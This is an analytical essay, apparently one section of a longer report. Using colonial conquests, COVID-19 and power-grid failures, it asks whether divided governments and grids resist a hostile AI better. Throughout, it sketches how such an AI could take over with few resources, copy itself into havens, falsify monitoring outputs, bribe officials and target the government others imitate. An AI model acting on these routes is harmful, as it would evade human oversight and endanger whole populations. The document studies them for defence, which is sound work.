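Hariri mainly studies why countries with old states tend to be less democratic today, but his statistics also cover who resisted colonisation. He expected states to resist better than groups of independent tribes because one ruler can organise a common defence, whereas separate tribes are tempted to free ride and invaders can play them off against each other.

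Hariri studied 111 countries outside Europe. An index of statehood up to 1500 combines whether each territory had a government above the level of tribes, whether that government was local, and how much of the present country it ruled. China scores 0.91 and the United States 0. Hidden causes might have produced both old states and later independence, so Hariri used the date when each region took up farming to predict statehood and based his analysis on the predicted part.

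Countries with older states were much less likely to become colonies, and any colonial rule was shorter. In the estimate with the most controls, a country with China's score would have spent about 180 fewer years under colonial rule than one with the American score. But when Europeans conquered an old state, they were more likely to govern through its existing rulers, which Hariri explains was easier than building a government from scratch. So a strong state was harder to conquer but easier to run afterwards, which fits what happened in Peru.

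Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, also studied 111 countries and asked whether and when each one lost its independence. Early development, meaning a long history of farming and statehood and better technology in 1500, made colonisation less likely and later. Together with distance from Europe, latitude and malaria, it explained over half of the variation in which countries Europeans colonised and almost half of the variation in when. The published version, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when?*, reaches the same conclusion. They class the Incas and Aztecs with the societies that were easy to dominate because, despite having states, both lacked steel weapons. Organisation seems to have helped most where the gap in weapons was modest.

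Both studies use modern countries as their units, so they count Chile as a former colony and leave out the centuries that the Mapuche spent outside Spanish control. Old states also tended to have more people and better weapons, so the results don't isolate the effect of unity. More importantly, the studies compare states with tribes, whereas almost everyone now lives in a state. Eighteenth-century India, where several organised states faced one intruder, more closely resembles the present world.

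*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes China's unity and Europe's fragmentation to where invaders came from. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years before 1800, while Europe had 114 independent states in 1300. All the major invasions of China came from the north, mostly by nomads on horseback, whereas Vikings, Arabs, Magyars and others attacked Europe from several sides.

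Their model represents a continent as a line. An enemy attacks at one end or at both, and rulers spend taxes on armies. An army of strength M has strength M − βt² at distance t from its capital, where β measures how quickly force weakens with distance. If the continent is divided and a severe attack comes from one end, the state on that frontier must defend against it alone while also competing with its neighbour, and it may go bankrupt. An empire can tax the safe interior to pay for the frontier's defence. If attacks come from both ends and β is large, two states do better than an empire, which struggles to guard two distant borders from one capital.

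In China, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run, and China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade on average. When unity failed, however, the wars could be deadlier. Europe had more wars, but before 1750 only two of them killed more than five million people, compared with five in China, where the worst wars involved the collapse or near-collapse of a whole empire. Ko and his co-authors warn that all such death tolls are highly speculative.

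In the model, competing states also protect at least as much of the continent as an empire does, because they have already armed against one another. This is the best formal support in this literature for the claim that division makes a society more robust, though the competing states have higher taxes and frequent wars.

A hostile AI could attack from every side at once, which would favour many states in the model only if force weakened quickly over distance. Distance hardly matters on a network, where one good security team can send a repair to every country in an afternoon, so β, the rate at which force weakens, is close to zero for software. It is still large for soldiers and for engineers who have to reach a damaged power station. This suggests sharing cyber defence but keeping armies national, the same split as under Vincent Ostrom's condition about scale.

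### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo offered Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as counterexamples to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined, or some godlike technology, before it could take over. Afonso, a Portuguese commander, helped draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean and had largely carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

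All three men had only a tiny fraction of the resources that the societies they attacked had. Cortés also knew very little about Mexico when he landed. Kokotajlo credits their success to a moderate lead in technology and greater diplomatic and strategic skill, which he guesses came from experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro's plan looks a lot like Cortés's. An AI might gain the same diplomatic and strategic advantage by being cleverer, and it could work through human followers who took its advice until it was in charge.

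Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on local divisions, though fragmentation isn't its main subject. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all relied on local allies. The invaders were divided too. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo was astonished that this infighting didn't ruin them, and infers that AIs could take over even while competing with each other. Menelik's purchase of French rifles suggests that defenders can sometimes exploit rivalry among outside powers, though he had decades of dealings with Europeans to learn from.

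Kokotajlo said at the outset that he wasn't a historian. He read several histories after publishing and reported that his opinion hadn't changed.

Some critics think Kokotajlo understated the technological gap. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, no horses and no experience of fighting cavalry, and Portuguese warships were better than anything else in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo accepts that technology was essential but denies that it made the Spaniards invincible. Many of them died in battle, some gave up their metal armour for Aztec padded cloth, and they came close to annihilation more than once. The dispute affects how large a technological lead a hostile AI would need. It matters less for the question of fragmentation, since Cortés needed Tlaxcala's help on either account.

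### Disease, famous cases and the need for workers

The most common objection is that disease explains the European conquests in the Americas. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which people there had no immunity. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s and led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox struck in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor.

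Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already seized Moctezuma and won over Tlaxcala before the epidemic, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Afonso's success is weaker evidence, because he took ports rather than empires, and Europeans didn't control much of inland Africa or Asia until centuries later. But disease can't be the whole explanation, since epidemics also hit the Mapuche, who still held off the Spanish. A hostile AI would have the Spaniards' advantage in full, because no human infection could harm it.

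The famous cases are also a biased sample. Kokotajlo mentioned in his talk that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen Spanish parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Portugal sent an army into Morocco in 1578 and lost its king and 8,000 soldiers in one battle. Counting all the attempts would give a small invading force much worse odds than counting only famous successes like those of Cortés and Pizarro.

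The resisters in these stories are famous because they held out. The Taíno of Hispaniola, in the Caribbean, lived under five main chiefs, and the Spaniards subdued them within about a decade of settling there in 1493. Many other small societies must have fallen with hardly any record of how. The Mapuche case therefore shows that some divided peoples have held out for a very long time, but not that they usually do.

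The conquerors also wanted workers. Spaniards lived off the tribute and forced labour of the people they ruled, so they generally left local chiefs in place to organise both. A hostile AI would at first need people to run power stations and make chips, so it would have a similar reason to keep governments working. It would lose that reason if robots could replace those workers. A group that was hard to govern could then no longer count on being left alone, since the AI could kill its members or take the resources it wanted.

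### What the delay was worth

Most of the resisters lost in the end.

| Society | Invasion began | Independence ended | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire | 1519 | 1521 | 2 |
| Inca empire and its mountain remnant | 1532 | 1572 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 1895 | 1936, restored 1941 | 41 |
| Indian states, Plassey to the Punjab | 1757 | 1849 | 92 |
| Maya of Yucatán and Petén | 1527 | 1697 | 170 |
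| Mapuche | 1550 | 1883 | 333 |

The extra years mattered a great deal to the people who lived them. About ten generations of Mapuche lived under their own chiefs and kept their language and most of their land. About 1.7 million people identified as Mapuche in Chile's 2017 census. Ethiopia gained four decades of independence and wide diplomatic recognition. That recognition didn't save it when Italy invaded in 1935, but it gave the exiled emperor a claim to return. He regained his throne in 1941 because Italy had gone to war with Britain, whose forces helped drive the Italians out. An AI that had taken over every country would have no rival power left to fight it.

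The longest resistances tended to end when the invader's technology advanced again. Chile had railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles when it occupied the Mapuche lands. Italy brought aircraft and mustard gas to Ethiopia in 1935. Delay protects people only while they can keep the technological gap from widening, which the Mapuche could do against Spain because its weapons changed slowly. A hostile AI that could improve its own software might leave humanity further behind each month.

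Delay might still help more against a hostile AI than it did against Spain. States that traced the AI's machines could cut off its chips and electricity, perhaps within a few months. The Incas could not have won by cutting off supplies to Seville, and they had no comparable way to use forty years of delay.

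## What COVID-19 showed about separate national defences

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent case of many governments facing one spreading threat with no authority above them. The World Health Organization (WHO) could advise governments but couldn't make them close a border or report what their doctors were seeing. Holding out against the virus for a year or two helped a great deal, because vaccines arrived in the meantime.

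Official counts missed most of the deaths, so researchers compare countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

### A late and partial warning

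In December 2019 doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor there, passed on a warning to colleagues in a private chat on 30 December, and the police then made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. The WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a notice that Wuhan's health commission had posted online. Twenty days later, on 20 January, China confirmed that the virus was passing between people. If infections double every five days, they grow sixteenfold in that time. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but many governments did little for most of February.

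One government's secrecy thus delayed all the others, as one would expect from the haven argument. But a single world government might not have warned people any sooner. *Application of the Policy Regime Framework to understand COVID-19 policy response* cites research that blames China's strict top-down structure for its poor early warning, which fits Vincent Ostrom's point that subordinates slant their reports to please the centre. Taiwan, which China keeps out of the WHO, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. Its officials remembered SARS in 2003 and distrusted Beijing's assurances.

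Governments also had reasons not to warn others. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the bans punished South Africa for its thorough surveillance. A government that found a hostile AI on its servers might likewise keep quiet for fear that other countries would cut its network links.

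### Spread from places without control

Countries that wanted to keep new variants out depended on what their neighbours could detect. According to *Genetic diversity of SARS-CoV-2 infections in Ghana from 2020-2021*, airport tests in Ghana found worrying variants in travellers from Nigeria, Ivory Coast and Burkina Faso, although those countries hadn't detected or reported them.

Bans aimed at particular countries often failed because the virus took another route. Iraq had such a ban from April to August 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading out of India. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* uses virus genomes to estimate that Delta entered Iraq about 12 times from southern Asia and 7 times (plausible range 2 to 15) from western Asia, which includes Iraq's neighbours. Several variants also spread to other countries through Türkiye, a hub for air travel,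 despite travel restrictions, according to *Genomic surveillance during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

Infections from abroad could also undo a country's own efforts to control the virus. *Importation of Alpha and Delta variants during the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Switzerland* cites earlier findings that Europeans who resumed travelling in summer 2020 carried a new variant into countries that had reduced infections, where it fuelled new epidemics. *From Diversity to Coordination*, a legal commentary from spring 2020, gives the example of Belgians who bore part of the risk of looser Dutch rules because Dutch people could cross the border.

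Strong states sometimes endangered others too. Scientists first identified the Alpha variant in England, which was sequencing more virus samples than almost any other country. But England also had a great many infections, and each one gave the virus another chance to mutate. A capable government that tolerates a threat can therefore do its neighbours as much harm as a poor one that can't detect it.

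### Islands that kept the virus out

New Zealand closed its borders to nearly all foreigners in March 2020 and made returning citizens quarantine in hotels. A few weeks of lockdown ended transmission inside the country, and people then lived fairly normally for most of the next year. Australia did much the same with more lockdowns. Taiwan controlled the virus without a national lockdown, mainly through early screening, quarantine, contact tracing and masks.

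The table pairs these three with countries of similar wealth and roughly similar population. The figures are excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, from the Lancet study *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*.

| Excluded the virus | Excess deaths | Comparable country | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −37.6 | Canada | 60.5 |
| New Zealand | −9.3 | Ireland | 12.5 |
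| Taiwan | −5.9 | South Korea | 4.4 |

The world average was 120, compared with 127 in Britain and 179 in the United States. If Australia had matched Canada's rate, about 47,000 more Australians would have died over the two years.

A negative figure means that fewer people died than expected. *The World Mortality Dataset* attributes this mostly to restrictions that also stopped influenza. The exact numbers are uncertain. A later estimate, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, still puts New Zealand and Taiwan below zero, but not Australia. The Lancet figure for Ireland implies about 1,200 excess deaths, although Ireland reported 5,900 COVID-19 deaths. Msemburi and colleagues warn against ranking countries, and their estimate for Germany fell from 195,000 deaths to 122,000 when they changed how they calculated expected deaths. The small gap between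 Taiwan and South Korea is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between Australia and the United States is too large to be an artefact of method.

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 countries and territories, adjusting for age. It identified five that clearly aimed to exclude or eliminate the virus: the three above, China and Singapore. These averaged 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the other 188 averaged 167 more than expected. This comparison makes exclusion look more effective than it was, because many of the 188 were poor countries with weak health services. High-income countries averaged 28 more deaths per 100,000 than expected.

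Boyd's team also found that among 39 islands that had banned all foreign arrivals, longer bans went with fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.62, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Among 120 mainland countries the correlation was only −0.13. When the researchers also accounted for government corruption, which they could do for just 19 islands, the length of the ban no longer had a statistically significant effect. Some of the apparent benefit of closed borders may therefore come from competent government. Causation may also run the other way, since a country that already had many infections had less reason to keep its borders closed.

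Results in South Korea and Norway suggest that a sealed border wasn't essential to keep deaths low. Norway shares a long land border with Sweden and had about 7 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 91 in Sweden. Mongolia, between Russia and China, was the only mainland country among the seven places where Boyd's team found fewer deaths than expected. It banned foreign arrivals for 406 days.

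A few infected people could defeat a country's efforts to keep the virus out. In mid-2020 the virus escaped from quarantine hotels in Melbourne, partly through security guards, and the resulting wave killed about 800 people. In August 2021 a single traveller from Sydney brought Delta to New Zealand, and within two months the country gave up on eliminating the virus. By then most adults could get a vaccine. When Omicron spread widely in early 2022, more than nine in ten New Zealanders aged 12 and over had had two doses.

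China held out longer but made worse use of the time. It abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, when many of its oldest people still hadn't received enough vaccine doses, and probably more than a million people died in the following two months.

### Parallel vaccine programmes

Having many separate vaccine projects helped. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021. Australia's University of Queensland had abandoned its candidate a month earlier because it made recipients test falsely positive for HIV, and a vaccine from the German company CureVac proved less than 50% effective in its main trial. These failures did little harm because projects in the United States, Britain, Germany, Russia, India and China had succeeded. New Zealand mostly used a vaccine that BioNTech, another German company, developed with the American company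 Pfizer. Vaccine research came close to following the best-shot rule.

The parallel projects weren't quite independent. BioNTech and Pfizer worked together across a border, and most designers targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so mutations there made nearly all the vaccines less effective.

Distribution went much less well. COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines between countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, COVAX's main source, stopped most exports in the spring when its own cases surged. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

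A program that detects copies of a hostile AI would in one way be easier to share than medical supplies, because copying it costs almost nothing. But a government might keep it secret for fear that the AI would study it, or that a rival would learn how the government's own systems worked.

### Governments that copied one another

Separate governments provide useful variety only if they decide differently. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, using the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. They found that almost 80% of the members adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, although the countries differed widely in their hospitals, age structure and how far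 the virus had spread.

The study's data run from 15 January to 30 March 2020 and cover five measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running public information campaigns. For each day after a country's first reported case, the researchers estimated the chance that it would adopt a measure it didn't yet have. The model included income, inequality, hospital beds, the share of older people, population density, the death rate from COVID-19 and the number of countries in the same region that already had the measure.

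Each earlier adoption in the region raised a country's rate of adoption by 32%, with a plausible range of 13% to 54%. A country was therefore about four times as likely to close its schools on a given day when five neighbours had already done so as when none had. A country's own death count was a poor predictor of adoption. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but responded more to what their neighbours did.

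Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments were largely imitating one another, and that some may have locked down too early or too late as a result. Their evidence for imitation is good but not conclusive. The virus spread between neighbours, so countries in one region may have faced the same danger on the same days. The researchers tried to allow for this by including reported deaths in their model, but deaths lag infections by weeks. Their findings also held when they allowed for the WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. Even so, a government that had watched Italy's hospitals fill up had good reason to follow Italy, and the method can't distinguish governments that learned from others from those that feared looking slow.

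Governments did not make their COVID-19 decisions independently. Suppose each of ten governments has a 20% chance of misjudging a threat. If they judge separately, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, but if nine copy the first, it is 20%. A hostile AI would then do best to mislead the government that the others copy.

Governments copying one another would help with tasks that every country must carry out, such as denying the AI a haven. In March 2020 most OECD members imposed costly restrictions within weeks, though no treaty required it. A shutdown order might spread in the same way once a few respected governments had issued it. But the study covers rich countries that are mostly friendly with one another, so it can't be used to predict how China or North Korea would react.

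Sweden was the best-known exception. It kept schools for younger children and most restaurants open, so the rest of Europe could watch a different policy. Years later, people still dispute what Sweden's experience showed, partly because the answer depends on which country it is compared with. By the Lancet figures, Sweden's excess death rate was slightly below Denmark's and about 13 times Norway's. A hostile AI probably wouldn't give governments years to work out which of them had been right.

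### Central and federal governments

Federations divide power within a country, so they provide another way to test whether division hurts. In western Europe, the federations of Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland had between 93 and 147 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, while the region's non-federal countries ranged from −48 in Iceland to 227 in Italy. Outside Europe, Australia is a federation, and so is Mexico, which had 325. These figures don't suggest that federal government was a large advantage or handicap, but they aren't adjusted for age, wealth or anything else.

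The case studies also reach different conclusions. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* credits the autonomy of Australia's states with fewer cases and deaths but describes friction between national and regional governments in Spain, Brazil and Nigeria. Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, found less legal and political conflict in Germany than in Italy, although Germany is more decentralised, and attributed this to Germany's institutions and political culture. *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe* similarly describes Germany's national government as a mediator among its states, whereas attempts to centralise in Italy and Spain met growing resistance.

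Switzerland closed its shops and restaurants about a week before Britain told people to stay at home, and its excess death rate was about a quarter lower. *Future Strategic Priorities of the Swiss Decentralized Healthcare System* nevertheless argues that central authority acts faster. It notes that Britain published its plan on 3 March 2020, ten days before Switzerland gave its national government emergency powers, but publishing a plan is not the same as acting on it.

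*Governance structure affects transboundary disease management under alternative objectives* makes a more abstract argument by modelling an epidemic in two neighbouring areas. A central manager who can choose different measures for each area always does better than two separate managers, and better than a central manager who must apply one rule to both. This is true by definition, because the first manager could pick any combination the others would. The result depends on the manager being well informed and wanting to protect both areas, which nobody could assume of an authority captured by a hostile AI.

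Internal borders sometimes worked as well as national ones. Canada's Atlantic provinces restricted entry from the rest of the country, and the Lancet study estimates 11 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in Newfoundland and Labrador and 18 in Nova Scotia, compared with 77 in Quebec. These provinces are small and remote, which must have helped, but they were still decision centres that could protect themselves without being sovereign states.

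### Where the comparison with an AI holds

A hostile AI copying itself onto rented machines would resemble the virus in several ways. Early delays would be harmful because the copies would multiply, and some governments wouldn't know what was running on machines in their territory. Countries that had cleared their own machines could be reinfected from places that hadn't.

Yang (2026) makes a similar comparison in the Asia Times article *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. He points out that a few states hold nuclear weapons in known places, while most AI risk isn't confined like this. Developers all over the world now use Chinese and American models through the same online marketplaces. He therefore thinks a hotline between two capitals is the wrong template.

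But a hostile AI, unlike a virus, could plan. The virus mutated at random, and the variants that spread best took over, whereas an AI could pick the country with the weakest police and wait there until it had enough copies of itself. An AI with access to a monitoring system might also change what the system reported, which the virus couldn't deliberately do to a swab test. An AI could offer a minister a missile design in return for being left alone, or cut the cables that governments need to warn one another.

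COVID-19 is therefore good evidence that a threat can survive in places that don't control it and keep returning to places that do. The world eradicated smallpox but has not eradicated COVID-19. The pandemic is very weak evidence that a threat can grow in a haven until it overpowers everyone else, because the virus gained no money, machines or allies from the countries where it spread. Even Peru, where deaths in 2020 and 2021 were nearly double the expected number, kept its government and army.

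### Closed borders and open cables

Islands are obvious candidates for refuges, places where people could survive a disaster that overwhelmed everyone else. Before COVID-19, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who also worked on the 193-country study, ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic. Australia came first, with New Zealand and Iceland close behind. All three had low excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

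Countries that kept COVID-19 out did so by stopping people, who were the main carriers of the virus, while ships went on bringing goods. A hostile AI would travel as data, so a country would have to cut or strictly filter its internet links to keep it out. That would interrupt payments, software updates and any service that runs on foreign servers. Tonga experienced this kind of disruption in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable and left it mostly offline for five weeks. Families struggled to receive money from relatives abroad, which makes up a large part of the country's income. Tonga had been almost free of COVID-19 until then, and its first outbreak began among port workers soon after ships arrived with aid.

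Cutting a country's internet cables wouldn't help if the AI was already on machines inside the country or hidden in equipment the country had to import. COVID-19 quarantine could end after a few weeks because nearly all infected travellers had stopped being infectious by then, whereas an idle copy of an AI could stay on a disk for years.

Waiting also worked for New Zealand because researchers elsewhere were making a vaccine. An island cut off from a hostile AI would similarly depend on people elsewhere defeating the AI. If nobody did, the AI could build more machines in the meantime, and the island might face a much stronger opponent when it reconnected.

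## Power grids that can split apart under attack

A country that has cut its internet cables may still share a power grid with its neighbours. The main grid of continental Europe joins more than two dozen countries, from Portugal to Ukraine, and a bad enough fault in one can cause blackouts in others. Texas, though only part of a country, mostly runs its own grid. The number of grids is therefore very different from the number of countries.

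### How a grid fails and restarts

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Most generators are heavy machines that spin in step, at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the extra load slows them all and this frequency falls. Operators then have to find more power or disconnect some customers.

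Generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage if the frequency or voltage goes too far out of range. Each one that disconnects makes the problem worse for the rest, so more follow. This cascade can black out a country in seconds.

Islanding means disconnecting part of a grid so that it runs on its own generation, which can stop a cascade of failures from spreading. The disconnected part keeps running only if it can generate roughly as much power as its customers need at that moment. A microgrid is a small network, such as a hospital campus or a town, that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. Most rooftop solar panels can't run on their own, because the inverter that converts their current for the grid switches off when the grid loses power, so a street full of panels may have no electricity even at noon.

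Restarting a grid after a total blackout is hard because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls. A black start begins with the few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric dams. Engineers use them to power a small area, start other stations from there, and gradually join the areas together.

### Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official investigation, the grids failed because their voltage rose too high. Power stations that had been helping to hold it down disconnected, which pushed it higher and caused more stations to disconnect. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch it on by hand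 and did not have time.

Automatic devices then cut the lines to France. This kept the rest of Europe lit, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes, but the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed about three seconds later. They had automatically disconnected customers, as planned, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, explains that this couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

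Spain's Balearic and Canary Islands and its two cities on the North African coast kept their power during the 2025 power outage, presumably because they run on separate systems, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Why has Lanzarote been spared from the power outage?* (2025). Other services were less separate. Some phone networks in the Canaries failed, and people couldn't reach the emergency services for several hours. Three places in Greenland lost telecommunications for about six hours because their satellite link ran through a cable in mainland Spain.

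Neighbouring countries helped greatly in the recovery. Spain's grid operator re-energised its first substation at 12:43 with power from France (Red Eléctrica 2025), and Morocco sent power too. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain also had eight black-start areas running by 15:30, but attempts failed in several regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal connects only to Spain, and its first black-start plant took more than three and a half hours to start. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's by 04:00.

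Cuba's grid is not connected to any neighbouring grid that could help restart it. When its largest power station failed in October 2024, the whole country lost power, and recovery took about four days. The plant supplied a large share of Cuba's electricity, but would barely matter on the European grid. Cuba was also short of fuel and spare parts, so its isolation is only part of the explanation.

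### The same storm on three grids

In February 2021, extreme cold hit Texas and the states to its north and east. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, could import at most 1,220 megawatts (MW) from other grids. Its neighbours SPP and MISO belong to the much larger eastern grid. The table uses figures from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by FERC, the American energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid standards.

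| Operator | Average capacity out of action | Largest cut for lack of power | Duration of those cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW | Nearly three days |
| SPP | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | Over four hours |
| MISO's southern region | 14,500 MW | 700 MW | Over two hours |

At the peak, MISO was importing nearly 13,000 MW from the east and passing some of it on to SPP. The imports overloaded some of MISO's lines, so it had to cut off some customers and send less to SPP, which then made its deepest power cuts. Even so, the connected grids did far better than Texas's. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died during the storm.

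Better links alone would not have prevented the blackouts in Texas. Even 13,000 MW of imports would have covered only about two-thirds of ERCOT's worst shortfall, and its nearest neighbours were short of power as well. Texas gas production also fell by 70%, partly because of the power cuts, according to FERC and NERC. The gas plants meant to keep the state's separate grid running depended on wells that needed electricity from that grid.

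ERCOT came close to a total blackout. At one point its operators had nine minutes to prevent further generator disconnections that could have caused one. A collapse probably wouldn't have spread to other states, because ERCOT's links use direct current, which carries power between grids without tying their frequencies together. Such links offer some of the benefits of a shared grid with less of the risk, if their controls respond well. Spain's direct-current line kept sending power to France until the last seconds before the blackout.

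### Ukraine and Poland under attack

Hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine twice before the full-scale war. On 23 December 2015, about 225,000 customers of three regional companies lost power for up to six hours. Almost a year later, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut off about a fifth of the city's power consumption for a little over an hour. Both times, workers restored power by switching equipment by hand.

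This complicates the lessons from Spain, where the investigators want to automate switching that people did too slowly. Automation can stop a cascade that lasts 90 seconds, but if an intruder has taken over the automation, a grid needs people who can work without it. A country that wants both automation and manual operation has to pay for equipment it may never use.

Missiles and occupation have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than hacking. Ukraine has lost the use of nearly two-thirds of the generating capacity it could turn up on demand, according to the International Energy Agency's roadmap *Empowering Ukraine through a Decentralised Energy System*. The roadmap recommends many small generators, which are less exposed to targeted attacks. By July 2026, Ukraine had about 1.8 gigawatts of small gas-fired generation and was building another 247 units averaging about 2 megawatts each,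 according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). In the town of Irpin, near Kyiv, a municipal gas plant supplies most residents, according to *Andrii Herus*, a page on the site of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada.

SAEE's *Cogeneration Breakthrough 2025* (2026), from the Ukrainian agency that promotes cogeneration plants, describes a network that no single strike can black out. That seems fair, but the plants' 1.8 GW is only about a tenth of what Ukraine uses on a cold winter day, and slightly less than the country can import from the European grid. Most of the small plants also burn gas, so hundreds of engines can depend on one fuel supply, and in October 2025 Russian strikes knocked out a large part of Ukraine's gas production.

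In Poland, attackers went after small sites directly. On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, they hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity production continued and the heat stayed on, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer attacks. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, described an attack on a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. Its turbine stopped, but staff reacted quickly and nobody lost heat.

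The Polish case supports division in one way, since nobody lost power in an attack on over 30 sites. But having many sites didn't stop one attacker from reaching all of them on the same day. The second plant was vulnerable partly because of a faulty configuration that CERT Polska says is common in Poland and probably abroad.

### Thousands of roofs and a few makers

The same worry applies to solar power, because its many owners rely on equipment from a few companies. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, ship about half of the world's solar inverters. Many inverters connect to their maker's servers so that owners can monitor their output and the maker can update the software. Whoever controlled those servers might be able to switch off a great many rooftop solar systems at once.

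Continental Europe's grid operators hold enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3 GW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. If an average home solar system produces 8 kilowatts (kW), 375,000 of them produce 3 GW, and several manufacturers each have much more than that installed in Europe. The panels would all have to be in full sun at once to produce that much, so the danger is greatest around midday in spring and summer.

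Nobody is known to have attacked a grid this way, but two incidents give some evidence of what could happen. In the minutes before the blackout in Spain, a safety setting was switching off rooftop systems in many homes because of the high voltage, and the grid operators could neither see nor control them. In November 2024 a Chinese maker reportedly disabled some of its inverters remotely in the United States and elsewhere, apparently over a dispute about where distributors could sell them.

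Lithuania has barred Chinese makers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW. The ban doesn't cover most homes, and in Ukraine household solar plants of 5 to 30 kW are the most common small generators, according to the country's Ministry of Energy. Buying from several makers would help, as it does with any monoculture. Letting operators see what rooftop panels are doing, as the Spanish investigation recommends, would make accidents easier to handle, but the connection would be safer if it carried only readings and no commands.

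### How long an island could last

Ukraine disconnected its whole grid from Russia and Belarus for a planned test hours before the invasion on 24 February 2022. The grid ran on its own for about three weeks, until engineers connected it to the European grid. Iceland's grid has always run on its own, almost entirely on hydroelectric and geothermal power. How long another region's grid could do so depends on which fuels it uses and which spare parts it has in stock. The figures below are rough and vary a lot between places.

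| Source of power | Fuel usually on hand | Likely limit after that |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital diesel generators | One to four days | Deliveries by road |
| Gas plants | Little, most rely on pipelines | Wells and pipelines that need power |
| Coal plants | One to three months | Mines and railways |
| Nuclear plants | Up to two years | New fuel, and a grid steady enough to use them |
| Water, wind and sun | No fuel needed | Spare parts, weather |

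If a region with two months of coal cut its consumption to 40% of normal, the coal would last about five months. The region would have to shut most factories while keeping hospitals, water pumps and food storage running.

Spare parts matter more after the first few months. Suppose a town has ten gas engines that each need a service kit every 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, and twenty kits in stock. All ten engines could run for about 36 weeks. If five were enough to meet demand, the town could alternate them and last well over a year, provided that it still had gas. Inverters fail more slowly. If they last twelve years and a region has an even mix of ages, 58% would still work after five years with no replacements.

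Large transformers are the hardest parts to replace, because few countries make them and a new one can take years to arrive. A region that relies on piped gas might last days on its own, or a few weeks if it has gas in storage. One with coal might last months, and one with plenty of hydroelectric power and a good store of parts might last several years. Few regions have tested this. The Spanish investigation recommends realistic tests of black starts and island running every three years, which suggests that operators aren't doing enough of them now.

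### Electricity for the AI

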